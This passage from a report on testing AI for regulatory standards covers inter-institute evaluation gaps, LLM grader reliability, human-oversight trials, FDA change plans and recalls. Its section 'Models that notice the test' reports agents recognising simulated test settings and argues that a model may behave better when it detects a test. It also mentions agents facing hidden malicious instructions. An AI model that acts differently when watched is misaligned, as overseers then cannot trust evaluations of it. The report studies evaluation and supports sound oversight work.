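Faults in the test environment also lowered the scores. The records showed signs of such faults in 13 per cent of one agent's failed attempts and 40 per cent of the other's. In one puzzle, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py", and this mistake alone caused four out of ten attempts to fail. In a test of dangerous abilities, such errors make a model look safer than it is.

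### Automated graders and agreement by chance

People can't read every answer in a large test, so evaluators often have another AI model grade the answers. In another part of the same exercise, two AI judges and human annotators all assessed whether agents had behaved safely when faced with fraud or the leaking of private data. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the humans on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent.

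The judges were usually more lenient than the human annotators. In one task, a user asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judges classified the request as harmless. In others, an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. The human annotators failed the agent for partly complying, while some judges passed it because it had not finished the task.

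Percentages like these are hard to interpret without knowing how often two graders would agree by luck. Suppose a person and an AI judge each assess 100 runs:

| | Judge: safe | Judge: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Person: safe** | 82 | 8 |
| **Person: unsafe** | 8 | 2 |

They agree on 84 runs out of 100, which sounds good. But each of them calls 90 per cent of the runs safe. If they had handed out those labels at random, they would have agreed on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 per cent. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

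κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is 0.02 / 0.18, or about 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The judge found only two of the ten unsafe runs. A judge that labeled every run safe would have had a kappa of zero, even though it would have agreed with the person more often, on 90 runs.

The fraud and privacy results look poor by the same reasoning. The human annotators passed about 35 per cent of tasks overall, so a judge that failed every task would have disagreed with them roughly 35 per cent of the time. The AI judges may have done little better than that in their worst languages.

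*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) examined 55 papers about evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no measure of agreement corrected for chance. This count is fairly reliable, because three AI models that coded the same papers largely agreed with Caban. The broader estimate that about 80 per cent of the papers used an unsuitable or incomplete measure, or none at all, is less reliable because the four coders disagreed much more about it. The papers also don't represent the whole field, since Caban chose them to cover the main kinds of failure.

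Caban also cites an experiment by Gurram that compared several automated graders with people. Two humans agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.84. A single AI judge reached 0.57 and a panel of three reached 0.43, so adding judges did not help. A program that looked for matching text scored 0.05, which is close to chance. Only the two humans would have met the minimum of 0.80 that Caban proposes for any test that decides whether a product complies with a rule.

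Agent tests can go wrong in other ways besides grading. In an airline-booking benchmark that Caban discusses, an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the tasks. In another experiment, replacing the AI model that simulated the customer changed an agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points.

Caban multiplies scores for the validity of the tasks, the simulated users and the grading to show how such errors accumulate. Scores of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.75 give 0.42. The point is reasonable, but the three scores measure different kinds of thing, so their product illustrates the accumulation of errors but doesn't measure it.

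### Three laboratories and one maths test

In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes each ran the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on the same public set of school maths problems. It should have been an easy case for agreement, since every problem has one right answer. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the results:

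| Institute | First score | Score after joint checking |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% |
| United Kingdom | – | 94.8% (± 0.6) |
| United States | – | 96.4% (± 0.5) |

The institutes shared their code and read the model's answers together. The gap came from differences in how their programs extracted the final answer and how much room the model had to write out its working. Before the correction, Singapore's error rate was nearly three times the American one. If a standard had set the pass mark at 92 per cent, the model would have failed in Singapore and passed in Washington. Testing on more problems would not have closed the gap, because the difference was not due to chance.

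On a reading test, the institutes deliberately wrote their own instructions for the model. On a scale of 0 to 100, the model scored 73.3 with the British instructions, 77.5 with the Singaporean and 82.7 with the American. The American institute had put more work into getting the model to perform well. Which approach is better depends on the purpose. Someone assessing a dangerous ability wants to know the best the model can do, while a customer wants to know how it performs with ordinary instructions. A standard has to specify which of these a test should measure.

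The second exercise, in early 2025, tested the safeguards of two models in ten languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report that the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts. Literal translation was inadequate, because a harmful request has to make sense in the local culture to be a fair test. The institutes also had to add a "not applicable" category for answers that nobody could sensibly label, such as gibberish. Annotators sometimes changed their minds when they reread a prompt.

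In the third exercise, on agents, the testers had trouble defining what counted as a pass or a failure. The first instructions to the AI judges listed ways to fail but not ways to pass, so the testers had to rewrite them. They also disagreed about how to score some tasks. For instance, if an agent sends a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name, it passes if that is considered safe and fails if it is not.

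The scores also mixed safety with competence. One agent scored eight percentage points higher in Farsi than in English on the privacy tasks. The Canadian testers suspected that it was worse at following the malicious instructions hidden in its material, rather than more cautious. They expected its safety in Farsi to fall as it got better at the language.

The last two exercises provide less evidence about agreement between laboratories than the number of participants suggests. In the language exercise, Singapore ran every test, and Australia and Japan each repeated the tests in one language. In the fraud and privacy tests, Singapore again did the main runs, while other institutes mostly translated and graded. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which analyzes each institute's role, identifies no later published exercise and notes that the United States did not take part in the third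 exercise.

The institutes have since turned to written guidance. According to NIST (2026), members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in San Diego in December 2025 and reached a preliminary consensus on automated evaluation. The network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on NIST's draft benchmark guidance and is written for outside testers. It recommends that testers define what they are measuring before they begin, score every model by the same criteria, and check automated grades against human grades on a representative sample.

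These rules are sensible, and the first exercise shows why testers need them. But the members' guidance so far covers only how to measure ability, which is the easier part. It leaves out agents, attempts to break through safeguards, tests of how a model is inclined to behave, and how to interpret the results.

In the maths test, the institutes reached similar scores only after their experts met every week and compared code. A company's chosen assessor and a market surveillance authority will not normally work that way, particularly in a dispute. To replace those meetings, a standard would have to give exact instructions, down to the rule for extracting an answer, or supply the test software.

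### Testing applications in use

Most companies buy a model and build it into another product. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit body owned by the country's media and technology regulator, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025 to test such products. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes how it paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of the participants were based in Singapore. Almost all the applications were already in use, though a person checked the output in most cases.

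The foundation reasoned that testing had concentrated on models, while the risk depends heavily on how they are used. A finished application also has more places to fail, because the company has connected the model to its own data, procedures and software. A clean test result for the model alone is little evidence that the application will retrieve the right customer's record.

The main practical finding was that testing still takes a lot of skilled labour. The organisers said in a statement published by the Singapore Economic Development Board that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. This is plausible, but it means that the outcome depends on who the experts are. The pilot could not measure how much, because only one or two firms tested each application. Having five firms test the same application independently would have been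 a better test of whether the method was ready for a standard.

The AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* sets out the follow-up work, which includes a voluntary starter kit for testing applications. The kit covers hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to attack. The foundation also planned to keep matching companies with testers, and had already recruited the first members of the next group.

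### Models that notice the test

Some models can tell they are being tested. In the 2025 agent exercise, testers found at least seven cases in English where an agent appeared to realise its surroundings were simulated. One agent created a false identity as instructed, then remarked that people should use "such simulations" responsibly. Poor imitations of real software explained many of these cases, but not all. Briefly's *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems*, a news account of the international AI Safety Report, relays the more general finding that models now distinguish tests from real use and that pre-release safety tests increasingly fail to predict how models behave after release.

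If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, better statistics cannot make the results valid. Suppose it misbehaves in 1 per cent of the runs it identifies as tests and 5 per cent of the others. Running more tests that it can identify will only measure the 1 per cent rate more precisely, and every laboratory that does so will get the same result. Volkswagen engineers programmed diesel cars to detect the official emissions test and run cleanly only while it lasted. A model may learn similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it. Tests can also overstate misbehaviour, for example when an agent carries out a harmful task because it treats the situation as unreal.

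The agent testers recommended more realistic tasks and tools. Those changes should help, but a good score before release would still need support from records of how the model behaves in use.

### Why face recognition is different

Face recognition is the strongest evidence that AI can have accepted tests. Governments and companies around the world rely on NIST's accuracy tests, even though the software uses machine learning, nobody can fully explain how it reaches its decisions, and companies keep changing it. In 2018 NIST reported the results of testing 127 algorithms on 26.6 million photographs. The best failed in about 0.2 per cent of searches, compared with 4 per cent in 2014, and few claims about progress in AI safety have such strong evidence.

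This was possible because the task is narrow and its answers can be checked. The software decides whether two photographs show the same person. Passport, visa and police records link the photographs to identities, so the right answer does not depend on anyone's opinion of the software. Those records contain some factual mistakes, but an investigator can correct them.

NIST also keeps its test photographs secret, so companies can't train on them. Developers send in their software and NIST runs all of it on its own computers, so the kind of setup differences that misled the three AI institutes rarely arise.

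Finally, the field agreed on how to count errors. A false match occurs when the software accepts two different people as the same person, and a false non-match occurs when it rejects two pictures of the same person. Making the software stricter reduces false matches but increases false non-matches, so a single accuracy figure would mean little. Evaluators therefore fix the false match rate and compare the false non-match rates. ISO/IEC 19795, an international series of standards on biometric testing begun in 2006, gives common definitions and reporting rules.

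Even so, the standard leaves much to context, including how many errors a user should accept. Software that wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons is excellent for unlocking a phone, which makes one comparison, but a police force that uses it to compare a suspect's picture with ten million others could expect about ten false matches. The ISO series therefore distinguishes between tests on stored images, trials with volunteers, and measurements in actual operation.

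An average can also hide unequal error rates. In 2019 NIST broke its results down by demographic group and found that many algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for some groups as for others. The tests had been repeatable all along, but they did not reveal the problem until somebody compared the groups. Even good software can be used badly. In 2020 Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams after a search based on a poor surveillance image. They could not have learned from a laboratory score how much weight to give the match.

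The conditions that helped face recognition hold for some other AI properties but not for many of those that concern legislators:

| Property | Defined task? | Known right answer? | Secret test data? | Agreed error measure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching faces | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transcribing speech | Yes | Mostly | Feasible | Yes |
| Solving maths problems | Yes | Yes | Feasible, but popular tests are public | Yes |
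| Resisting a named disturbance, such as blurred images | Yes | Usually | Feasible | Mostly |
| Refusing harmful requests | Partly | Not in borderline cases | Feasible | Partly |
| Treating people without bias | No | Rarely | Feasible | No |
| Acting safely as an agent | No | Often disputed | Feasible, but the model may notice the test | No |

Keeping test problems secret is the easiest condition to meet. Prandi and colleagues note that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on data from the same set of school maths problems, which makes a high score on that set less informative. A public laboratory could write new problems and keep them secret. It is much harder to provide a right answer where people disagree about what it should be.

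Robustness is in the middle of the table because it can be tested once somebody specifies the disturbance. The right balance between false alarms and missed cases still depends on the use. Tamponi and colleagues compare a video filter for children, which should block some harmless videos if that keeps out the harmful ones, with a shoplifting detector, whose owner may accept false alarms to catch most thieves.

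A committee can sometimes make a property testable by narrowing it. There is no agreed test for "free of bias", but a laboratory can easily check whether a recruitment program gives the same score to two CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, using CVs that the provider has never seen. The result would be repeatable, and most people would agree that a difference in scores is a fault. A program could still pass this test and mark women down for years spent raising children.

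## Experiments with people who use AI

When a program ranks job applications, a recruiter usually reads the ranking and decides whom to interview. The AI Act treats such human oversight as a safeguard, so it relies on people to catch errors that remain after a model has passed its tests. The best evidence on how well people do this comes from medicine, where researchers have run randomised trials.

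### Medical chatbots and the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom medical scenarios, each describing someone with symptoms at home. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions.

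The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 answers, with at most two from any one person. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

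| | Named at least one relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using these models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

All three models would have met a standard that required them to name a relevant condition in 90 per cent of cases. Yet the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people using the models. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they chose a course of action.

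The models named a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time when they had the full scenario, but in only about 69 per cent of conversations with participants. The researchers read 30 of these conversations and found that participants gave incomplete information at the start of 16. In seven of the 16, the participant later mentioned more symptoms.

Participants also left a relevant condition out of their final answer in roughly half or more of the conversations that mentioned one. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34 per cent of these were correct. The conditions in participants' final answers were correct only slightly more often, at 38.7 per cent, so participants had little success in picking out the correct suggestions.

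The model responses also contributed to the errors. Two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One model response correctly recommended emergency care, and the other advised lying down in a dark room.

The study used models from 2024, and a newer chatbot might ask better follow-up questions. The participants were not ill, and real patients might describe their symptoms more carefully or panic. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about current products, but the study shows that a model can score high when tested alone and still not help its users.

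### Why simulated patients were a poor substitute

Trials with people are expensive, so Bean and colleagues tried two cheaper tests. In the first, they gave the models 236 medical licensing exam questions about the same medical conditions. The scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did using the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80 per cent on the questions while its users scored below 20 per cent on the matching scenario.

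They then had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations. The simulated patients did considerably better than real people, choosing the right course 57.3 per cent of the time and naming a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time. Their results also varied much less. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course or none did.

The simulation was also poor at predicting which scenarios people would find difficult. When simulated patients did ten percentage points better on one scenario than another, real users did only about two or three points better at choosing the right course of action. Simulated and real users' results for naming conditions were unrelated. A likely reason is that a language model reports symptoms from the text it is given more completely and uniformly than people do. A better simulator might work, but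 someone would first have to check it against real users.

### When professionals and AI work together

Doctors do not necessarily benefit from a model's medical advice, even though they can judge it better than most patients can. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76 per cent, against 74 per cent for those without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a more favourable trial by Everett and colleagues, published in 2026. Doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion, but doctors and AI together did not clearly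 outperform the AI alone.

A person can improve on a model's answers only if the person gets some cases right that the model gets wrong, and somebody knows which cases those are. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found that the AI alone was right on 68.9 per cent of items. People were right on another 8.9 per cent where the AI was wrong, so always picking the correct answer when the two differed would have raised the score to 77.8 per cent. Choosing between them by confidence achieved only 69.3 per cent, because the model was about as confident when wrong as when right.

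*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) describes a stock-ordering experiment in which people and AI did better together than separately. A conventional optimisation program first recommended an order, and then a person, a language model or both in turn worked from its recommendation. Across three versions of the task, with the same customer demand each time, the combination scored 0.534 on average, while the better of the two working separately scored 0.484. The gain of about 10 per cent is very unlikely to be due to chance.

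These results fit a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better. Requiring a person to make every final decision may therefore reduce accuracy as models improve, although there can be other reasons to require it, such as giving an applicant someone to appeal to.

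### Automation bias and how to count it

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest measurement of it. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

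Some recent studies report much smaller figures. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), specialists estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples before and after seeing an AI estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the proportion was above 25 per cent. Correct advice led them to correct a wrong judgement 29 times. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists worked both with and without AI. They adopted a wrong AI answer and became less accurate in 12 observations, or 0.2 per cent, and their accuracy improved more often than it fell.

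Part of the difference arises because the researchers divided by different totals. Suppose an AI system is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases and its users follow it in 25 of those 50. The users also make 75 other mistakes. Automation bias then affects 50 per cent of the system's errors, 2.5 per cent of all cases and 25 per cent of the users' errors. All three figures are correct, but a provider would prefer to advertise the lowest. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) quotes a figure of the third kind. When 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans, automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI.

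The share of the system's errors that people catch is the most useful measure of whether they are an effective safeguard. If they catch errors in a small share of all cases, that may only mean the system was seldom wrong during the trial.

### What a standard could require

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is less demanding than resisting the bias, so a provider might argue that a training slide is enough to meet the requirement.

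CEN's draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, was open for public enquiry in Germany from 7 August to 7 October 2026. It is mainly for organisations in any sector that put AI systems on the market. Its clauses cover reaction time, overload, functions for overriding or reversing an output, and testing for automation bias.

The override functions are the easiest to check. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) suggests confirming that an operator can take control at any time. Laboratory staff can press the stop button and see whether the system reaches a safe state, even without an agreed method for evaluating the model.

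Reaction time and overload can also be measured, but they need to be considered together. Suppose one nurse handles alerts from a monitoring system. An average of twelve arrive each hour, and each takes about four minutes, so she is busy for 48 minutes and free for 12. But if alerts arrive at random and some take much longer than others, the usual queueing formula gives an average wait of 16 minutes before she can start on one. If patients need a response within ten minutes, she is overloaded. With six alerts an hour, the average wait would be under three minutes. A provider could state how many alerts its system produces, but only the hospital knows how many nurses will be on duty.

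The clause on testing for automation bias is much less specific. In CEN's draft, it shares a page with a clause on awareness of the bias and the start of another on interpreting outputs, which leaves no room for a detailed test protocol. Non-binding guidance from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), is more concrete. It suggests that the provider build in a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and that the organisation using the system run this mode with its own staff before release. In the agency's example, an insulin system proposes an unsuitable dose and the doctor has to notice and correct it.

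A full test would also need a comparison without AI. For a hospital triage assistant, the tester could recruit nurses from several hospitals and give them past cases for which doctors had established the right answer. Each nurse would assess some cases with the assistant and others without it, in random order, and the tester would plant errors in randomly chosen cases. The results might look like this:

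| | Nurses right without the assistant | Nurses right with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where its advice is correct | 80% | 92% |
| Cases where its advice is wrong | 80% | 50% |

If the assistant is wrong in 5 per cent of real cases, nurses using it would be right about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent without it. The assistant alone would do better, at 95 per cent, because the nurses would catch only half of its errors and would reject 8 per cent of its correct advice. A standard should require both the share of errors caught and the share of correct advice rejected, because nurses who rejected all advice would catch every error.

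If a test plants a mistake in every fifth case, nurses will soon become suspicious, whereas in real use mistakes may be so rare that nurses stop looking for them. If the assistant misses 0.6 per cent of urgent patients, a nurse would have to see nearly 1,700 urgent patients to encounter ten misses. A short test will therefore probably make people look more vigilant than they are at work. Starting with a run of correct advice, as Dratsch and colleagues did, should reduce this effect but is unlikely to remove it.

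There is no agreed share of errors that an overseer should catch. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) notes that there is no ground truth for "safe enough" on which to base such a threshold. A standard could still require providers to use the measured share in their risk calculations. If nurses catch half of the planted errors, the provider could not claim that oversight removes more than half of the risk from such errors. If the remaining risk exceeded the provider's own limit, it would have to improve the assistant or add another safeguard.

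### Who can run the test

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares such experiments with checklists. With a checklist, an auditor can quickly confirm that a stop button exists and that staff have had training, but staff may still miss errors. Experiments measure whether staff catch errors, but they are expensive and need specialists, and their results may not apply to another workplace. It is also unclear whether a company should repeat them after every software update or change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two by running an experiment where the checklist leaves doubt.

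The provider could sensibly run the full experiment before sale, with users like its future customers, and publish the results and experimental conditions. Each hospital or employer could then run a smaller version with its own staff. Written cases can make these experiments cheaper. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a breast-imaging study that used synthetic written cases. Its participants judged text descriptions rather than real images, so the results may not apply to radiologists reading images on a screen.

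Only the deployer can measure some things, such as how long staff actually spend on each case and whether managers discourage them from overruling the system. The deployer can also count overrides, but the count is hard to interpret. If recruiters overrule a ranking program in 1 per cent of cases, the program may be excellent or the recruiters may not be reading the applications. To find out which, the employer could have someone judge a sample of applications without seeing the ranking. Logs alone will not show which explanation is right. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a record can satisfy a duty to keep logs and still fail to show that effective oversight was possible.

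prEN 18229-3 is mainly for providers, so it can at most require them to specify these measurements in their instructions. Article 26 of the Act makes deployers responsible for assigning competent, trained staff with enough authority.

### Can oversight legitimise a bad system?

Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government, thinks rules on human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies and found two flaws. The first is that people are largely unable to do the oversight the policies expect of them. The second is that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms, because officials can point to the person overseeing them, and they give officials someone convenient to blame when something goes wrong.

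The trials above support much of his first point. Experienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions, and the people in Xu and colleagues' experiment gained mainly by adopting correct AI answers, seldom by catching wrong ones. Explanations may not help much either. According to *AI Consilium*, Jabbour and colleagues found that biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate even when the system showed visual explanations.

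The reply is that oversight can be held to a requirement like any other safeguard. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) defines the effectiveness of oversight as the reduction in the likelihood and severity of harm, so a company could not show that its oversight is effective by naming a supervisor. Green partly agrees, since he wants governments to test oversight experimentally before they adopt an algorithm and to keep monitoring it afterwards.

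They still differ on what a good test result would justify. Suppose a welfare agency uses an algorithm to look for fraud, and a trial shows that caseworkers catch 90 per cent of its false accusations. Someone might object that the agency should not be scoring benefit claimants at all. Meeting an oversight standard would not resolve that objection, and a certificate could make it harder to raise. But Green's criticism is weaker against a standard that can lead to a refusal. If caseworkers caught only 20 per cent of the false accusations, the agency could no longer cite their oversight as an adequate safeguard.

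### After the trial ends

Even well-run trials observe people only briefly. The participants in the medical chatbot study answered at most two scenarios each, and the radiologists read 50 mammograms. Over several months, staff may learn where a system tends to fail and catch more of its errors. They may also come to expect it to be right, or lose practice at making the judgement themselves.

Organisations may also change how they work when they adopt AI. Suppose a nurse needs six minutes to assess a patient without the assistant and four with it. A manager who sees the trial results might schedule 15 patients an hour instead of ten, which removes the time the nurse could have used to check the advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not make specialists follow wrong advice more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. Green also warns that the way an algorithm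 is used can change over time. A score that an agency introduced as one piece of advice among several may become the usual basis for its decisions.

A hospital group could study these changes by introducing the assistant in a randomly chosen half of its emergency departments and comparing them with the rest after six months or a year. It could also repeat the planted-error test during normal work. AESIA advises against forced errors in live systems because they could cause real ones. Airport screening software avoids this by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags and alerting the screener to the fake straight afterwards. An employer could similarly place a strong fictional applicant near the bottom of the ranking and check whether any recruiter opens the application.

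## AI products already under rules: medical devices, hiring tools and automated vehicles

Outsiders need records from many users to learn how a class of AI products performs in ordinary use. A few products have been under binding rules long enough to produce such records. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised AI medical devices since 1995. The federal road-safety regulator has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021, and New York City has enforced an audit requirement for hiring software since 2023.

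### Approving a medical device's updates in advance

A manufacturer that changes a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness generally has to apply to FDA again. A company that retrains its AI every few months would have to apply repeatedly or leave the model unchanged. FDA therefore lets manufacturers include a predetermined change control plan, which describes future updates, in their application for the device. If the agency authorises the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without applying again.

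FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts, which the August 2025 edition keeps:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes and the performance they should achieve.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the new version and release it. It fixes the acceptance criteria in advance.
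- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination, and explains how the tests keep those risks under control.

Fibresolve has been through this process. Doctors use the program to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a form of lung scarring, from CT scans before they resort to invasive tests such as a biopsy. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes Fibresolve's first major update. The paper's team includes the program's maker.

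Version 1 used only the scan. The planned modification was a second model that also took account of the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. Under the protocol, version 2 had to meet the targets set for the original device, a sensitivity above 30 per cent and a specificity above 80 per cent. The maker also had to show that neither figure had fallen by more than ten percentage points. It ran both versions on the same 300 patients:

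| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom the program identified | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| Patients without the disease whom it correctly ruled out | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |

The 95 per cent interval for the change in sensitivity ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1. Version 2 therefore passed easily, although the data do not show that it is better than version 1. An impact assessment would also have to cover patients with no breathing test, for whom the program falls back on version 1. The sample included 29 of these patients.

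The plan made the update checkable, because an inspector can compare the result with a margin the maker could no longer change. But the margin was generous. Version 1 found only 41 per cent of the patients with the disease, so a loss of ten points would have meant finding about a quarter fewer patients. The maker also tested the update on the same 300 patients as version 1. In its guidance, FDA asks manufacturers how they will stop developers from learning too much about a test set they use repeatedly, and this becomes harder with each update.

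The guidance gives a hypothetical example of what a plan does and doesn't allow. A manufacturer plans to retrain a patient monitor to raise fewer false alarms while keeping its sensitivity within a set margin of the original device's. If the retrained monitor passes, the manufacturer can release it. But if the monitor turns out to predict a crisis before it begins, the manufacturer needs a new application to advertise this ability, for which FDA never reviewed a testing method.

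Comparing each version with the original, as in this example, prevents a gradual decline. If each update were instead compared with its predecessor and allowed to be up to four points worse, five updates could lower sensitivity by 20 points even though each one passed.

If a manufacturer departs from its plan, its device is generally "adulterated and misbranded" under the statute, and FDA can seize it or ask a court to stop its sale. In another of the agency's examples, a company makes exactly the change it described but has to apply again because it judges the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol.

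These plans only work for changes that manufacturers can foresee. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, a 2026 article on a proposal to bring them into European medical-device law, points out that makers of innovative devices often cannot anticipate changes when they apply. The AI Act already allows such plans. In the United States, few manufacturers used them at first. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts 28 plans among the 168 AI devices that the agency authorised in 2024. These are too few and too recent to show whether devices with plans are safer than those without.

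### What the recalls show

The FDA clears nearly all AI medical devices through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This route does not require a prospective trial on people. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 cleared devices with the agency's recall records up to November 2024.

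Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices, or 6.3 per cent, in 182 recall events. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of these events. Of the 182 events, 79, or 43.4 per cent, came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate earlier researchers had found for 510(k) devices in general.

That comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, because many AI devices are new, and a device cleared in 2023 could only have had an early recall by November 2024. But recalls do seem to be concentrated early. Using a method that allows for different periods of follow-up, Lee and colleagues estimated that manufacturers recall 3.4 per cent of devices in the first year and only about another 3.1 per cent in the next two years combined.

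Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 per cent interval 1.6 to 4.7), after Lee and colleagues adjusted for specialty, FDA clearance period and type of company. The type of company mattered even more, with publicly traded companies making 53 per cent of the devices but accounting for 92 per cent of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too soon. Large companies may also have more customers to notice faults and more staff to handle a recall, so some of the difference may reflect better detection.

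A follow-up found a weaker link with clinical evidence. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices, of which manufacturers had recalled 43, after a median of 458 days. The raw figures look much like the earlier ones:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
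| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Part of this gap comes from the kinds of device involved. Manufacturers recalled 12.1 per cent of products that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1 per cent of standalone software. After Ren and colleagues adjusted for this and other differences, devices with no information about a clinical study had a recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with such information. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so there could be a strong link or none. They still report an increased risk, because they had decided to accept any factor with at least an 80 per cent probability of raising the risk.

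The two studies cover largely the same devices, so they are not independent evidence. Together they make it plausible that clinical testing prevents some recalls, but they do not establish how many. Clinical testing does not prevent all recalls. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) reports on high-risk devices for treating patients, most of which contain no AI. Of the devices FDA approved during a ten-year period, more than a third later had serious recalls, and researchers found no major features that consistently predicted which ones would.

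Ren and colleagues found that the most common problem among 43 recalled devices, recorded for 12 of them, was that someone had not used the product as its manufacturer expected. This may be their most useful finding for standards, because a test of the model alone would probably not have revealed the problem.

Recalls are also an incomplete measure of harm. If a program and the radiologist both miss a tumour, nobody may connect the late diagnosis with the software. Manufacturers also differ in how cautious they are, so a device that has hurt no one may be recalled while a dangerous one stays on sale. Trials that follow patients could reveal more about harm, but they are rare, according to the title of a 2026 article, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

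### New York's hiring law and the impact ratio

Medical regulators choose their measures device by device, whereas New York City wrote one measure into its rules for every hiring tool. City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tool.

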